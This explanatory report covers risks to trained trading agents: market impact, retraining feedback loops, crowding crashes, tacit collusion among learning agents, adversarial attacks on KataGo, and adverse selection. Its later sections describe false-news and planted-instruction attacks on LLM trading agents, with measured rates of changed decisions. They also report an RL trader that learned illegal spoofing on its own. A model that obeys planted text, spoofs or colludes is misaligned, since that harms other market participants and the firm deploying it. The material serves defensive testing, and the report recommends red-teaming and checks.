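Traders usually split a large order into many small ones and place them over hours or days. *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* (2018) gives the average price change between the first and last of these as

$$I=Y\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}},$$

where $Q$ is the size of the whole order, $V$ is the volume that all traders exchange in a day, $\sigma$ is the share's daily volatility and $Y$ is a constant of about 1. Because of the square root, an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far.

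Take a share with a daily volatility of 2% and a daily volume of \$100 million, and an agent that expects to gain 30 basis points on each trade before impact. With $Y=1$, the formula gives:

| Share of daily volume | Order | Price movement (basis points) | Left of the 30-point edge | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | \$250,000 | 10 | 20 | \$500 |
| 1% | \$1,000,000 | 20 | 10 | \$1,000 |
| 2.25% | \$2,250,000 | 30 | 0 | \$0 |
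| 4% | \$4,000,000 | 40 | −10 | −\$4,000 |

Profit is highest at 1% of daily volume, where impact uses up two-thirds of the edge. The two-thirds figure is the same for any volatility and any value of $Y$, so an agent trading at its most profitable size keeps only a third of the edge it had in a backtest without impact.

The table simplifies by counting the whole price movement as the cost of the trade. The agent buys its first shares before the price has moved far. If the price rises along a square-root path during the order, as *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) reports, the average cost per share is only two-thirds of the full movement. But the agent must also sell. If the effect of its purchase has faded by then, buying and selling together cost four-thirds of the movement, and the edge disappears at about 1.3% of daily volume instead of 2.25%.

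The best evidence for the square-root law of price impact comes from Japan. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. Their 2,299 estimates of the exponent, made separately for each heavily traded share in two periods, averaged 0.489. A simulation in which the true exponent was exactly 0.5 produced the same average and nearly the same spread.

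The constant is much less certain than the exponent. In Tokyo it averaged 0.84 across shares but 1.5 across 1,293 active traders. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) estimates it at about 0.7 for Apple, or 0.34 after correcting for errors in working out which anonymous orders belonged together. The size at which an edge disappears is inversely proportional to the square of the constant. In the example, that size is 1% of daily volume with a constant of 1.5 and almost 20% with a constant of 0.34. A developer who takes the constant from a published study could therefore misjudge the agent's capacity by a large factor.

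*Co-impact* (2018) finds that the formula works fairly well only for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume. For smaller orders, the price moves further in the order's direction than the formula predicts. The paper's explanation is that other traders are often buying or selling the same share at the same time, and the market responds to the combined order. If others are buying 4% of daily volume while an agent buys 0.25%, the price rises by 41 basis points, not the 10 that the formula predicts for the agent's order alone. A small agent can therefore face the price change of a much larger order if enough others trade as it does.

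Researchers still disagree about why impact follows a square-root law. Sato and Kanazawa's data contradict two leading theories, both of which derive the exponent from how traders split their orders. The formula describes averages over mostly ordinary days, and without an agreed explanation it is hard to know how well it would hold in a crisis.

On ordinary days, though, the square-root formula estimates trading costs better than the proportional charge in many simulators. If both give 20 basis points for an order of 1% of volume, then for an order a quarter of that size the proportional charge is 5 basis points, while the square-root formula gives 10. An agent trained with the proportional charge learns to make many small trades, which cost twice as much in the market as in the simulator.

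### Retraining on prices the agent has moved

Once the agent is trading, the data its developers use to retrain it includes its own effect on prices. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem for any model whose predictions influence what it predicts. Its example is a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

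In a simple trading version, a share would rise by $a$ basis points without the agent. The agent buys in proportion to its forecast, and its buying changes the rise by $e$ points for each point of the forecast, so

$$\text{outcome}=a+e\times\text{forecast}.$$

If the agent's purchases push the price up during the period it is forecasting, $e$ is positive. If it buys just before the period begins, it raises the starting price and leaves less of a rise to come, so $e$ is negative. After each period, the developer retrains the agent to forecast the outcome it has just seen. With $a=10$ and a first forecast of 10, the forecasts are:

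| Retraining | $e=0.5$ | $e=-0.5$ | $e=1.2$ | $e=-1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 5 | 22 | −5 |
| Second | 17.5 | 7.5 | 36.4 | 17.5 |
| Third | 18.8 | 6.3 | 53.7 | −16.3 |
| Eventually | 20 | 6.7 | Grows without limit | Swings ever more widely |

When $e$ is between −1 and 1, the forecast settles at $a/(1-e)$. When $e$ is above 1, each forecast causes a rise larger than itself, so the next forecast is higher. This would not last long in a real market, because the agent would run out of money or other traders would sell to it.

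Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

$\varepsilon$ measures how far the outcomes can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the *loss*, the penalty for a wrong forecast, and $\beta$ is the maximum rate at which the slope of the loss can change. If the loss is half the squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ both equal 1 and the condition reduces to the one in the trading example. When each retraining uses a finite amount of data, the guarantee requires $\varepsilon$ to be below half the limit set by this condition. The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution of outcomes, which rules out regime changes and rivals who learn.

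A stable forecast can be perfectly accurate without being profitable. In the first column, the agent ends up forecasting a rise of 20 points and gets one, but half of the rise comes from its own buying and may disappear when it sells. If the agent gets more capital and $e$ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the stable forecast goes from 12.5 to 50, and it looks to the developer as if the signal has become four times as strong.

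Rewarding accuracy can make matters worse. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 60%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 62.5%, which exactly matches the chance of heads it produces. But a forecast of 66.7% has a smaller average squared error, even though the true chance is then only 63.3%, because it makes the coin less random. Similarly, an agent rewarded for accuracy can do better by pushing prices towards its forecasts. Its reward should be the profit it has left after closing the position.

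Keeping older data helps in some cases. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from several earlier versions of a model converges for a wider range of problems. In the last column of the table, averaging the two most recent outcomes equally would dampen the swings until the forecast settled at 4. Averaging would not help when $e$ is above 1, because every past outcome points in the same direction.

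### When others find the same pattern

Other traders can remove an edge even if the agent's orders are tiny. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) studied 97 characteristics that academic papers had reported as predictors of US share returns. For each characteristic, it measured the return from buying the shares predicted to do well and selling short those predicted to do badly (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply). Compared with the period covered by the original study's data, the average return was 26% lower between the end of that period and the study's publication, and 58% lower after publication.

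A strategy that made 10% a year in the original study would have made 7.4% a year between the end of the study's data and its publication, and 4.2% afterwards. Few traders could have known about the finding before publication, so McLean and Pontiff treat the first drop as the most that overfitting can explain. They attribute the second drop, equal to 32% of the original return, to investors who learned from the papers.

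The second drop could have other causes, such as the fall in trading costs over those decades. It also seems to vary by country. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the Globe*, examined 241 such patterns in 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. That fits the explanation that competition removes the profits, if traders commit the most money to pursuing them in American markets. An agent's private signals are unpublished, but rivals with the same data and similar algorithms may still find them.

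Declining profits also encourage borrowing. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy that each day buys the shares that did worst the day before and sells short those that did best. Before costs, its average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. A fund could keep its returns up only by borrowing to take larger positions relative to its capital, which left it less able to absorb losses if others with the same positions began to sell.

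### When falling prices force more selling

Some strategies have to sell when prices fall. If each 1% fall leads them to sell enough to push the price down by another $e$%, an initial fall of $a$% grows to a total of $a/(1-e)$%, as in the retraining example. With $e=0.5$, a 10% fall becomes a 20% fall.

*Portfolio insurance* was a strategy of this kind. In a simple version, a fund has \$100 million and aims to keep at least \$80 million. It holds shares worth three times the difference, or \$60 million, and keeps the rest in cash. If shares fall by 10%, its shares are worth \$54 million and the whole fund is worth \$94 million. It should now hold only \$42 million in shares, so it sells \$12 million. This works reasonably well for one fund in a large market.

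By October 1987, investors were using portfolio insurance on \$60 billion to \$90 billion of US shares, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, which investigated that month's crash. The market fell by about 10% in the three days to Friday 16 October. Under their formulas, the insurers should have sold at least \$12 billion, but they had sold less than \$4 billion, and other traders could guess that more sales were coming. On Monday the insurers sold about \$4 billion in index futures and \$2 billion in shares, and the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%.

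Portfolio insurance can't be the whole explanation for the 1987 crash. *The International Crash of October 1987* (Roll, 1988) compared 23 national markets. All of them fell that month, and 18 fell further than the United States in local currency, although few had much portfolio insurance. The insurers' selling may well have determined how fast the US market fell on Monday 19 October without starting the decline.

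The losses of August 2007 were almost invisible from outside, and the S&P 500 rose on both 7 and 8 August. Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on 7, 8 and 9 August, then gained 5.92% on 10 August. A fund with positions four times as large would have lost about 25% of its capital in the first three days, but its loss would have shrunk to about 7% if it had held on through the fourth. Selling on the third day would have locked in the full loss and added to other funds' losses.

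Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. In their account, these sales caused losses at other funds with similar holdings, which then cut their own positions. The quick rebound supports this, since prices would have been less likely to recover if the funds had been wrong about the companies. But they had no records of the funds' trades, so they inferred the selling from a simulated strategy, and they called their conclusion tentative.

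In February 2018, the loop was built into the design of some volatility funds. The VIX index measures the volatility that traders expect in US shares, and some funds sell VIX futures so that investors can bet against it. Suppose such a fund has \$1 billion and has sold \$1 billion of futures. If the futures rise by 20%, the fund has \$800 million left and owes futures worth \$1.2 billion, so it must buy back \$400 million by the end of the day to make the two amounts equal again. After the same rise, funds that bet on the VIX going up with twofold leverage must also buy \$400 million of futures for every \$1 billion in assets they had. *The Equity Market Turbulence of 5 February* (Sushko and Turner, 2018) explains that both kinds of fund were therefore buying at the same time, and that other traders knew it.

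On 5 February the S&P 500 fell 4.1% and the VIX rose from 17 to 37. The largest fund betting against volatility, which held about \$1.9 billion, lost more than 90% of its value in a day, and its issuer closed it. The forced buying is a good explanation for the jump in the futures, much of which came around and after the stock market's close. It explains less of the fall in shares, which came earlier in the day, amid worries about inflation and interest rates.

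These strategies followed rules that people had written, and human traders made the decisions behind Long-Term Capital Management's losses in 1998. A learned policy could behave the same way without anyone intending it. If cutting positions after losses earned higher rewards in training, the agent will sell as prices fall, and its developer may not discover this by reading the code.

### The losses of 2025 and 2026

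Quant funds, which trade by computer, have had several periods of losses since the summer of 2025. Their losses between June and late July 2025 were unusual because the market was calm and rising. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that these funds lost 4.2% while US shares gained about 8%. Fund managers who pick shares by studying companies did not have similar losses.

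MSCI, which sells risk models, found that shares of unprofitable companies and shares that many funds had sold short were rising together. Funds with short positions in these shares lost more than a standard model would predict by adding up the separate effects. MSCI's measure of crowding also fell for several popular strategies, which suggests that some funds were closing positions they had in common.

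But MSCI did not have the funds' holdings, so it could not tell how much of the loss came from the funds' own buying and how much from other investors' enthusiasm for weak companies. Either way, a stress test that raises volatility would have missed the losses, because they built up over two months of ordinary trading.

*AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August*, a July 2026 Reuters report by Mackenzie and Cooper, cites Goldman's estimate that systematic funds' gain for the year had dropped from 14.4% on 22 June to 10.8%. The losses came from bets against some of the most crowded parts of the market. The report also mentions volatile chipmaker shares and heavy borrowing by small investors in South Korea. Funds run by human stock pickers lost 2.2% over the same period, so the losses were not limited to algorithmic funds.

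Different types of fund also began to lose money on the same days. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) reports Goldman's finding that stock-picking, systematic and multi-strategy funds never all fell by more than 0.8% on the same day from the pandemic to the end of 2025. By mid-October 2026, this had happened three times that year. The third was on 15 October, when investors were selling AI-related shares after US inflation was higher than expected.

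October's results are difficult to explain by crowding alone, although they are what one would expect if funds with similar positions were selling them. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn't Escape the AI Slump in October* reports that an index of market-neutral funds lost 2.48%, its worst October on record, while the S&P 500 lost only 0.87%. Market-neutral funds balance their purchases with short sales so that moves in the whole market should cancel out.

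Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026) also mentions political turmoil in Brazil and France and trouble in credit markets. Some large funds made money, including D.E. Shaw's Composite fund, which gained 0.7%, and Quantedge, which gained 7.2%.

In China, the general fall in the market explains much of what quant funds lost in October. According to Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026), all six types of quant strategy without short positions lost more than 10% that month, but none trailed its benchmark index by more than 4.4 percentage points. Market-neutral strategies lost 3% to 5%, which is harder to attribute to the market as a whole.

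The clearest feedback loop of 2026 came from funds that adjust their holdings to keep volatility constant. If the market becomes twice as volatile, such a fund must halve its position. These funds sold about \$400 billion of shares between mid-October and 25 November, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*. Goldman estimated that funds that follow price trends would sell another \$68 billion within five trading days. The sales were large enough to have made the fall in share prices worse, but investors also had new doubts about the value of AI companies. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff* reports that Nvidia's shares fell 23% in one week.

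None of these reports shows that trained agents caused the losses. "Systematic" covers everything from a one-line rule to a neural network, and the figures are averages over whole groups of funds. Finding out what trained agents did would require records of which programs sold, when, and what triggered the sales. Even then, a program can amplify a fall without starting it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) cites research that found high-speed traders amplified the "flash crash" of May 2010 but did not start it.

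### Agents that learn to hold back

Learning agents can also raise each other's profits. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several agents know what an asset is worth and trade on that knowledge. The more each agent trades, the more the asset's price reveals about its value, so the agents would earn the most as a group by trading cautiously. But any one agent could earn even more by trading heavily while the others held back.

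The agents used *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a running score for every action in every situation and usually picks the action with the highest score. They could not communicate. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in each experiment, and the agents' profits typically ended up between the competitive level and what a cartel would earn.

In markets with little random trading and many investors who ignore short-term news, the agents learned a strategy that worked something like a threat. They traded cautiously as long as prices moved moderately. After a large price movement, which suggested that someone had traded heavily, they all traded heavily for a while, and everyone's profits fell.

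In noisier markets, the same high profits came from a fault in learning. Suppose an agent places a large order and unrelated traders happen to buy at the same time. The agent pays too much, gives large orders a low score and stops placing them, so the score is never corrected. After a lucky large order, the agent places more of them, and the inflated score soon comes down. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and all the agents end up trading too little.

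Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether such agents would punish one that deviated from cartel-like trading. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to trade more heavily for a single period, and compared its rival's behavior in the copy and the original. The Q-learning traders had moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel-like trading, but the rival did not react. The deviating agent gained 23% of a normal period's competitive profit. When the market had little noise, the rival reacted somewhat, but deviating was still profitable.

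These results agree with Dou and colleagues about the learning fault but offer less support for the threats. This may be because Tran and Yu's basic market leaves out investors who ignore news, and Dou and colleagues' theory requires many such investors for threats to work.

An experiment with a language model gave another reason not to infer collusion from high profits. When Tran and Yu trained a small model against copies of itself, it learned to order a quantity equal to the asset value stated in its instructions. In one market this happened to earn about as much as a cartel would, but the model traded the same way alone.

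Results from other simulated markets are mixed. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) finds signs of tacit collusion among learning bidders, particularly where the network limits how much power can flow. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) describes competition in which one adaptive agent takes most of the business.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", arguing that it means a secret agreement and that Dou and colleagues say there was none. The distinction matters in law, because competition authorities mostly look for communication or shared intent. It matters less to someone buying an agent, who needs to know whether its profits will last when an unfamiliar trader enters the market. In Tran and Yu's test, a rival that traded more heavily would have taken some of the profits.

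It is also unclear whether live agents could learn to do this. Dou and colleagues' simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one decision a second during US trading hours, that would take between three and about 8,500 years. Agents could settle much faster by training together in a simulator, where a developer would also be most likely to mistake the result for skill.

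### Tests for capacity and crowding

The first test is to repeat the backtest at several sizes, using the square-root formula to deduct the cost of market impact. The developer should try a range of constants in the formula, such as 0.34, 1 and 1.5, and note the size at which profit peaks for each. If the planned size is profitable only with the lowest constant, it is probably too big for the market. Retraining the agent at each size would show whether it learns to trade less.

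A live trial can measure impact directly if the agent ignores a random half of its signals. The developer then compares price moves after the signals the agent traded on with those after the signals it skipped. Because the agent skips signals at random, any systematic difference comes from its trading. If prices typically move by 50 basis points over the holding period, the developer needs about 1,600 signals to detect an impact of 5 basis points. The agent also gives up half its trades during the trial. If that is too many, the developer could have it skip one signal in ten instead, but the trial would take longer.

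To look for crowding, the developer can compare the agent's daily returns with those of simple, well-known strategies, such as buying recent winners or buying yesterday's losers. If a few of these explain most of the agent's returns, many other funds probably hold similar positions. The developer should then check how those strategies performed in August 2007, the summer of 2025 and October 2026, even if the agent has no record for those dates. If the agent is built on a commercial language model, the developer can also give the same data to several other models and count how often they choose the same trades. In an earlier version of their paper, Dou and colleagues warn that trading systems built on similar models may come to behave alike.

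The next step is to simulate a crowded exit. Suppose the agent wants to sell 1% of a share's daily volume while others with the same position sell 8%. By the formula for combined orders, the price falls by 60 basis points instead of 20. If volatility has also doubled, it falls by 120. An agent with leverage of four and all its money in such positions would lose almost 5% of its capital on the exit alone. The developer should also check what makes the agent sell. A rule that cuts positions after a 10% drawdown protects a single account, but if many funds have the same rule, their sales can lower prices and trigger more sales, as with portfolio insurance.

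In a simulator with artificial traders, a developer can use copies of the agent to represent other traders with similar strategies. Running one, five and then twenty copies shows how quickly profit per copy falls. If it rises instead, the copies may have learned to limit their trading, and the developer can repeat Tran and Yu's test by forcing one copy to trade heavily. The developer should also test the agent against rivals from a separate training run, since copies trained together may behave in ways that other agents don't.

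All of these tests rely on guesses about other traders. Nobody outside the largest brokers can see what most funds hold, and the brokers publish only averages. Comparing past returns is an imperfect substitute for seeing holdings, because two funds can hold different shares for years and still sell them for the same reason. Bruno Schneller of Erlen Capital Management said after the October losses that much of the industry had been making the same bet "even when portfolios look very different on paper". An agent that barely resembles any known strategy may still share a lender, a risk limit or a language model with funds its developer has never heard of.

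## Testing against people who exploit the agent

Other traders may look for situations in which an agent makes mistakes and then create those situations. Good results against ordinary opponents don't show that an agent can withstand this. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go, where a program that loses to amateurs learned to beat one of the strongest players in the world.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

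Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could get the output of KataGo's network for any position but had no access to the network's internal settings.

Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search (that is, without looking ahead through possible moves) by tricking it into ending games too early. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped this attack completely. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it exploited a different weakness by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

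The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 steps of search per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. With ten million steps of search, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. It typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

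Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional Go player, needed a handicap for his 2026 match against KataGo, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). But a Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team beat a top-ranked KataGo bot even after giving it a nine-stone head start. The expert used the ring attack, which he had learned by studying the adversary's games.

KataGo probably has this weakness because it trained by self-play, against copies of itself. If no copy can attack a ring, building one doesn't lead to losses in training, and the program never learns to avoid it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested another explanation, that KataGo's type of network evaluates groups of stones too locally. They trained a Go program with a different type, a vision transformer, and it had the same weakness. They consider self-play a likely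 remaining cause but have not proved it.

KataGo's developers had added practice games that start from ring positions. Tseng and colleagues tested that version and also put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. Both kinds of extra training worked well against the attacks used in training, but newly trained adversaries still won often.

| Defence | KataGo's search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
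|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 steps of search, but in only 4% at 4,096. KataGo has had more training since 2024, so these rates may not apply to the current version. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences.

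Exploiting a live trading agent is harder for a rival trader than beating the Go program was for its adversary, which could play as many free games as it needed against an unchanging copy of the program. Each experiment on a live agent costs the rival money, and the attack must earn more than it costs. But if the agent relies on a commercial language model, the rival can buy access to the same model and practise on it.

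### Exploitability with more than two players

Nobody can calculate KataGo's exploitability exactly, because that would require finding the opponent that beats it most often, but results against a trained adversary give a minimum. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, equilibrium play averages zero. KataGo lost 97.3% of its games against the adversary, so its exploitability is at least 0.946, out of a maximum of 1.

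*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents to exploit an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. These opponents won about 1.0 units a round against an early version of the agent, but only about 0.25 against versions with much more self-play. Self-play can therefore reduce exploitability. However, a low estimate may also mean that the attacker was weak, so a report should state how much training the attacker had. In another two-player test, described in the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, a trained exploiter succeeded against one policy 96% of the time from one side and 91% from the other. The overview also finds that training against a varied population of opponents can help.

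In a market, even perfect equilibrium play would not make an agent safe. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three choose the same number, nobody gains or loses. Otherwise, the two in the majority win half a point each and the third player loses one point. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 1. An agent that learned to choose 0 in self-play loses a point every round to two opponents who choose 1.

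Ge and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a player can't secure an equal share in such games unless all its opponents use the same strategy and are limited in how they adapt. Traders in a market meet neither condition, and they can also cooperate. *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (2012) describes a game in which three lemonade sellers choose places around an island and divide 24 units of trade. If two sellers set up on opposite sides, the third gets 6 units wherever it goes, instead of an equal share of 8.

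It would not help either if all the gains and losses in a market summed to zero. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* points out that any two-player game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a dummy player whose gain or loss offsets the other two players' total. The two original players still face the same problem.

The stakes also change in a market, because other traders choose when and how much to trade with the agent. Suppose an agent makes 1 cent a share on 90 orders of 100 shares, and loses 5 cents a share on 10 orders of 2,000 shares. It wins 90% of its trades and loses \$910. If it trained only on orders of 100 shares, its training results would not reveal the problem.

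### Losing to people who know more

A counterparty can sometimes beat an agent just by turning down offers that are bad for the counterparty. *Adverse selection* means losing because better-informed counterparties accept mainly the offers that are bad for the agent.

Suppose a program buys houses and offers its own estimate of what each is worth. Its errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5%. If sellers know the true value and accept only offers above it, the program buys only the houses it has overvalued. The average of the positive half of a bell curve is

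$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\approx0.8\times5\%=4\%,$$

so the program overpays by about 4% on completed deals. A check of its estimates on all houses would still show an average error of zero.

The obvious remedy is to offer less than the estimate. The table shows two cases: sellers insist on the full value, or they will give up as much as 5% for a quick sale. A negative number means the program pays less than the house is worth.

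| Offer | Full value: share accepting | Full value: overpayment | Quick sale: share accepting | Quick sale: overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the estimate | 50% | 4.0% | 84% | 1.4% |
| 5 points lower | 16% | 2.6% | 50% | −1.0% |
| 10 points lower | 2% | 1.9% | 16% | −2.4% |

If sellers care only about price, the program never buys a house for less than it is worth, whatever discount it applies. Lower offers only reduce the average overpayment and the number of deals. To make money, the program needs sellers who will accept less for a quick sale, and their discount must also cover the cost of repairs, interest and resale. Better estimates help too, since halving the standard deviation halves the 4% loss.

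The same thing happens to an agent that offers to buy a share at \$99.98 and sell it at \$100.02. It earns 2 cents a share from a customer with no special information. If a better-informed trader buys just before the price rises by 10 cents, the agent loses 8 cents a share. It therefore loses money overall once informed traders account for more than a fifth of its volume.

### What went wrong at Zillow Offers

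Zillow, a US property website, began buying houses directly from owners in 2018, intending to resell them within months. It announced that it was closing this business, Zillow Offers, in its shareholder letter of 2 November 2021. In the third quarter of that year, it had bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. It wrote down the value of its houses by \$304 million because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to get for them. The write-down was about 7% of the cost of the houses it owned. The 7% also reflects expected selling costs, so it isn't directly comparable with the 4% overpayment in the example.

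Zillow blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. US house price growth had slowed from about 2% a month in the spring of 2021 to about 1% a month in the autumn. If a program forecasts growth of 2% a month and prices rise by only 1%, a house held for five months sells for about 5% less than planned. This would happen even if the program had valued the house perfectly on the day of purchase.

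Adverse selection was a risk for the whole industry. *Why Is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) found that such companies concentrated on markets where houses were easy to sell and easy for software to value. According to the paper, quick automated offers miss details that owners know, which exposes the companies to adverse selection. The paper predates Zillow's losses, so it doesn't show how much of those losses adverse selection caused.

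Zillow's own decisions also mattered. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2021 that the company had tried to buy houses faster by offering more than its algorithms and staff estimated they were worth. Its competitor Opendoor bought 15,181 homes in the same quarter, during the same national slowdown, and reported a gross profit of \$202 million. But it took large write-downs in 2022, when prices fell in many of its markets.

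The slowdown and the higher offers probably explain most of the sudden loss, since owners already knew more than Zillow in the spring, when its resales were going well. But owners' knowledge can add to the losses from a slowdown. If a local market weakens before the program lowers its offers, those offers are too high, and owners who have noticed the change are more likely to accept them.

Zillow could have measured adverse selection separately by comparing the houses it bought with similar ones whose owners refused its offers and sold elsewhere. If the refused houses sold for 5% less than forecast and the purchased ones for 8% less, the market would account for about 5 points and adverse selection for about 3. Zillow's filings do not include this comparison. A developer can make this comparison possible by recording every offer the agent makes, including refused ones.

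### False orders and planted text

Some traders go further and give an agent false information. *Spoofing* means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, to create a false impression of supply or demand. It is illegal in the United States and many other countries. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) estimated that 31% of large orders on a cryptocurrency exchange over four days in December 2024 could have misled the market. The study did not establish what the traders intended, so this figure measures how open the market was to manipulation rather than how much spoofing took place.

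A firm's own agent may also learn to spoof. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a reinforcement-learning trader, told only to maximise profit, discovered the tactic. A developer should therefore examine the orders an agent cancels as well as those it completes.

Agents that read news have another weakness, because anyone can publish false news. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested this in about 10,000 trading decisions on 15 US shares. Made-up news changed the agent's decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for text that tried to give the agent new instructions. None of 150 decisions changed when the researchers repeated them without planted text.

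The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model. On a selection of the strongest attacks, GPT-4o-mini changed its decision 65% of the time, the larger GPT-4o 44%, and GPT-5 45%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item labelled as adversarial, but changed its decision 46% of the time when the item looked like ordinary news. A developer who labels the false items in a test may therefore greatly overestimate the agent's resistance to them.

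An agent should react to serious news if it has good reason to believe it, so a changed decision isn't always a mistake. It doesn't always lose money either. In a two-month simulation with \$10,000 accounts, repeated false good news left the agent \$1,309 better off on average, because most of the shares rose, but it also deepened the maximum drawdown by 7.9 percentage points. Repeated false bad news cost the agent an average of \$309.

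False news succeeded 9% of the time in a system where several analyst models reported to a single decision-maker, and 74% of the time when models debated each other. Adding more models can therefore make false news more likely to succeed if they all read the same false story and persuade one another.

Manipulated text also affected trading in other experiments, though the attackers had different kinds of access. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered headlines on one day of a 14-month simulation in ways that human readers would not notice. This cut annual returns by as much as 17.7 percentage points, although *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) gives the average reduction as 3.67 points. The system still made a profit, so its owner might not have noticed the attack.

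*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changed 26.67% of an agent's decisions in a Bitcoin simulation. The attacker had unusual advantages, since 69% of the news the agent retrieved was false and the attacker could influence the agent's instructions. Letting the agent compare the text with past prices made it more robust.

An agent can also receive false information from sources other than the news. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) altered one part of a trading system at a time, such as its record of what it owned. Small changes could lead an agent to put too much money into a few positions and suffer large drawdowns.

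Published designs offer little protection. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 15 academic trading systems and found none that both verified where a news item came from and checked it against other sources. Seven had released their code, and none of those seven had a mechanism outside the language model to enforce a position limit or sell automatically to cap losses. Commercial systems may be safer, but the study did not examine them.

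In another test, three 2026 models each sold their whole position after being given the text of a false press release. The release had cut the value of Emulex, a US technology company, by \$2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. It fooled human investors too, so putting a person in charge is not a complete remedy.

### Checks before the agent trades

An independent team should try to make the agent lose money. The developers freeze a copy of the agent and give the team its code, data and instructions. The team can train adversaries against the copy, search past data for the agent's worst decisions and try trading against it by hand. The team should do all this in a simulator, because false orders in a live market could break the law.

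For each attack, the team should record the agent's loss, the attacker's profit after costs and the effort needed to find the attack. A profit-seeking rival is unlikely to use an attack that costs \$500 and earns \$300, but someone who wants to do damage might. After the developers fix a weakness, the team should train new adversaries against the fixed agent, because the old ones will probably fail even if the weakness remains. It should train some of the new adversaries from scratch to look for different kinds of attack.

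The firm should also break down the agent's results by counterparty. A useful measure is how much each trade has gained or lost five minutes later at the mid-price. For example, an agent that posts buying and selling prices might have these results in a month:

| Counterparty | Shares | Gain per share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small investors' brokers | 600,000 | 1.5 cents | \$9,000 |
| Pension funds | 300,000 | 0.5 cents | \$1,500 |
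| A fast trading firm | 100,000 | −6 cents | −\$6,000 |

The agent makes \$4,500 overall, but it would lose \$1,500 if the fast firm doubled its trading and nothing else changed. The agent could offer that firm worse prices or refuse to trade with it. On an exchange that hides traders' identities, the developer can group trades by venue, order size and time of day instead. With dozens of groups, some will appear to lose money by chance, so the developer should check whether the losses continue in later trades.

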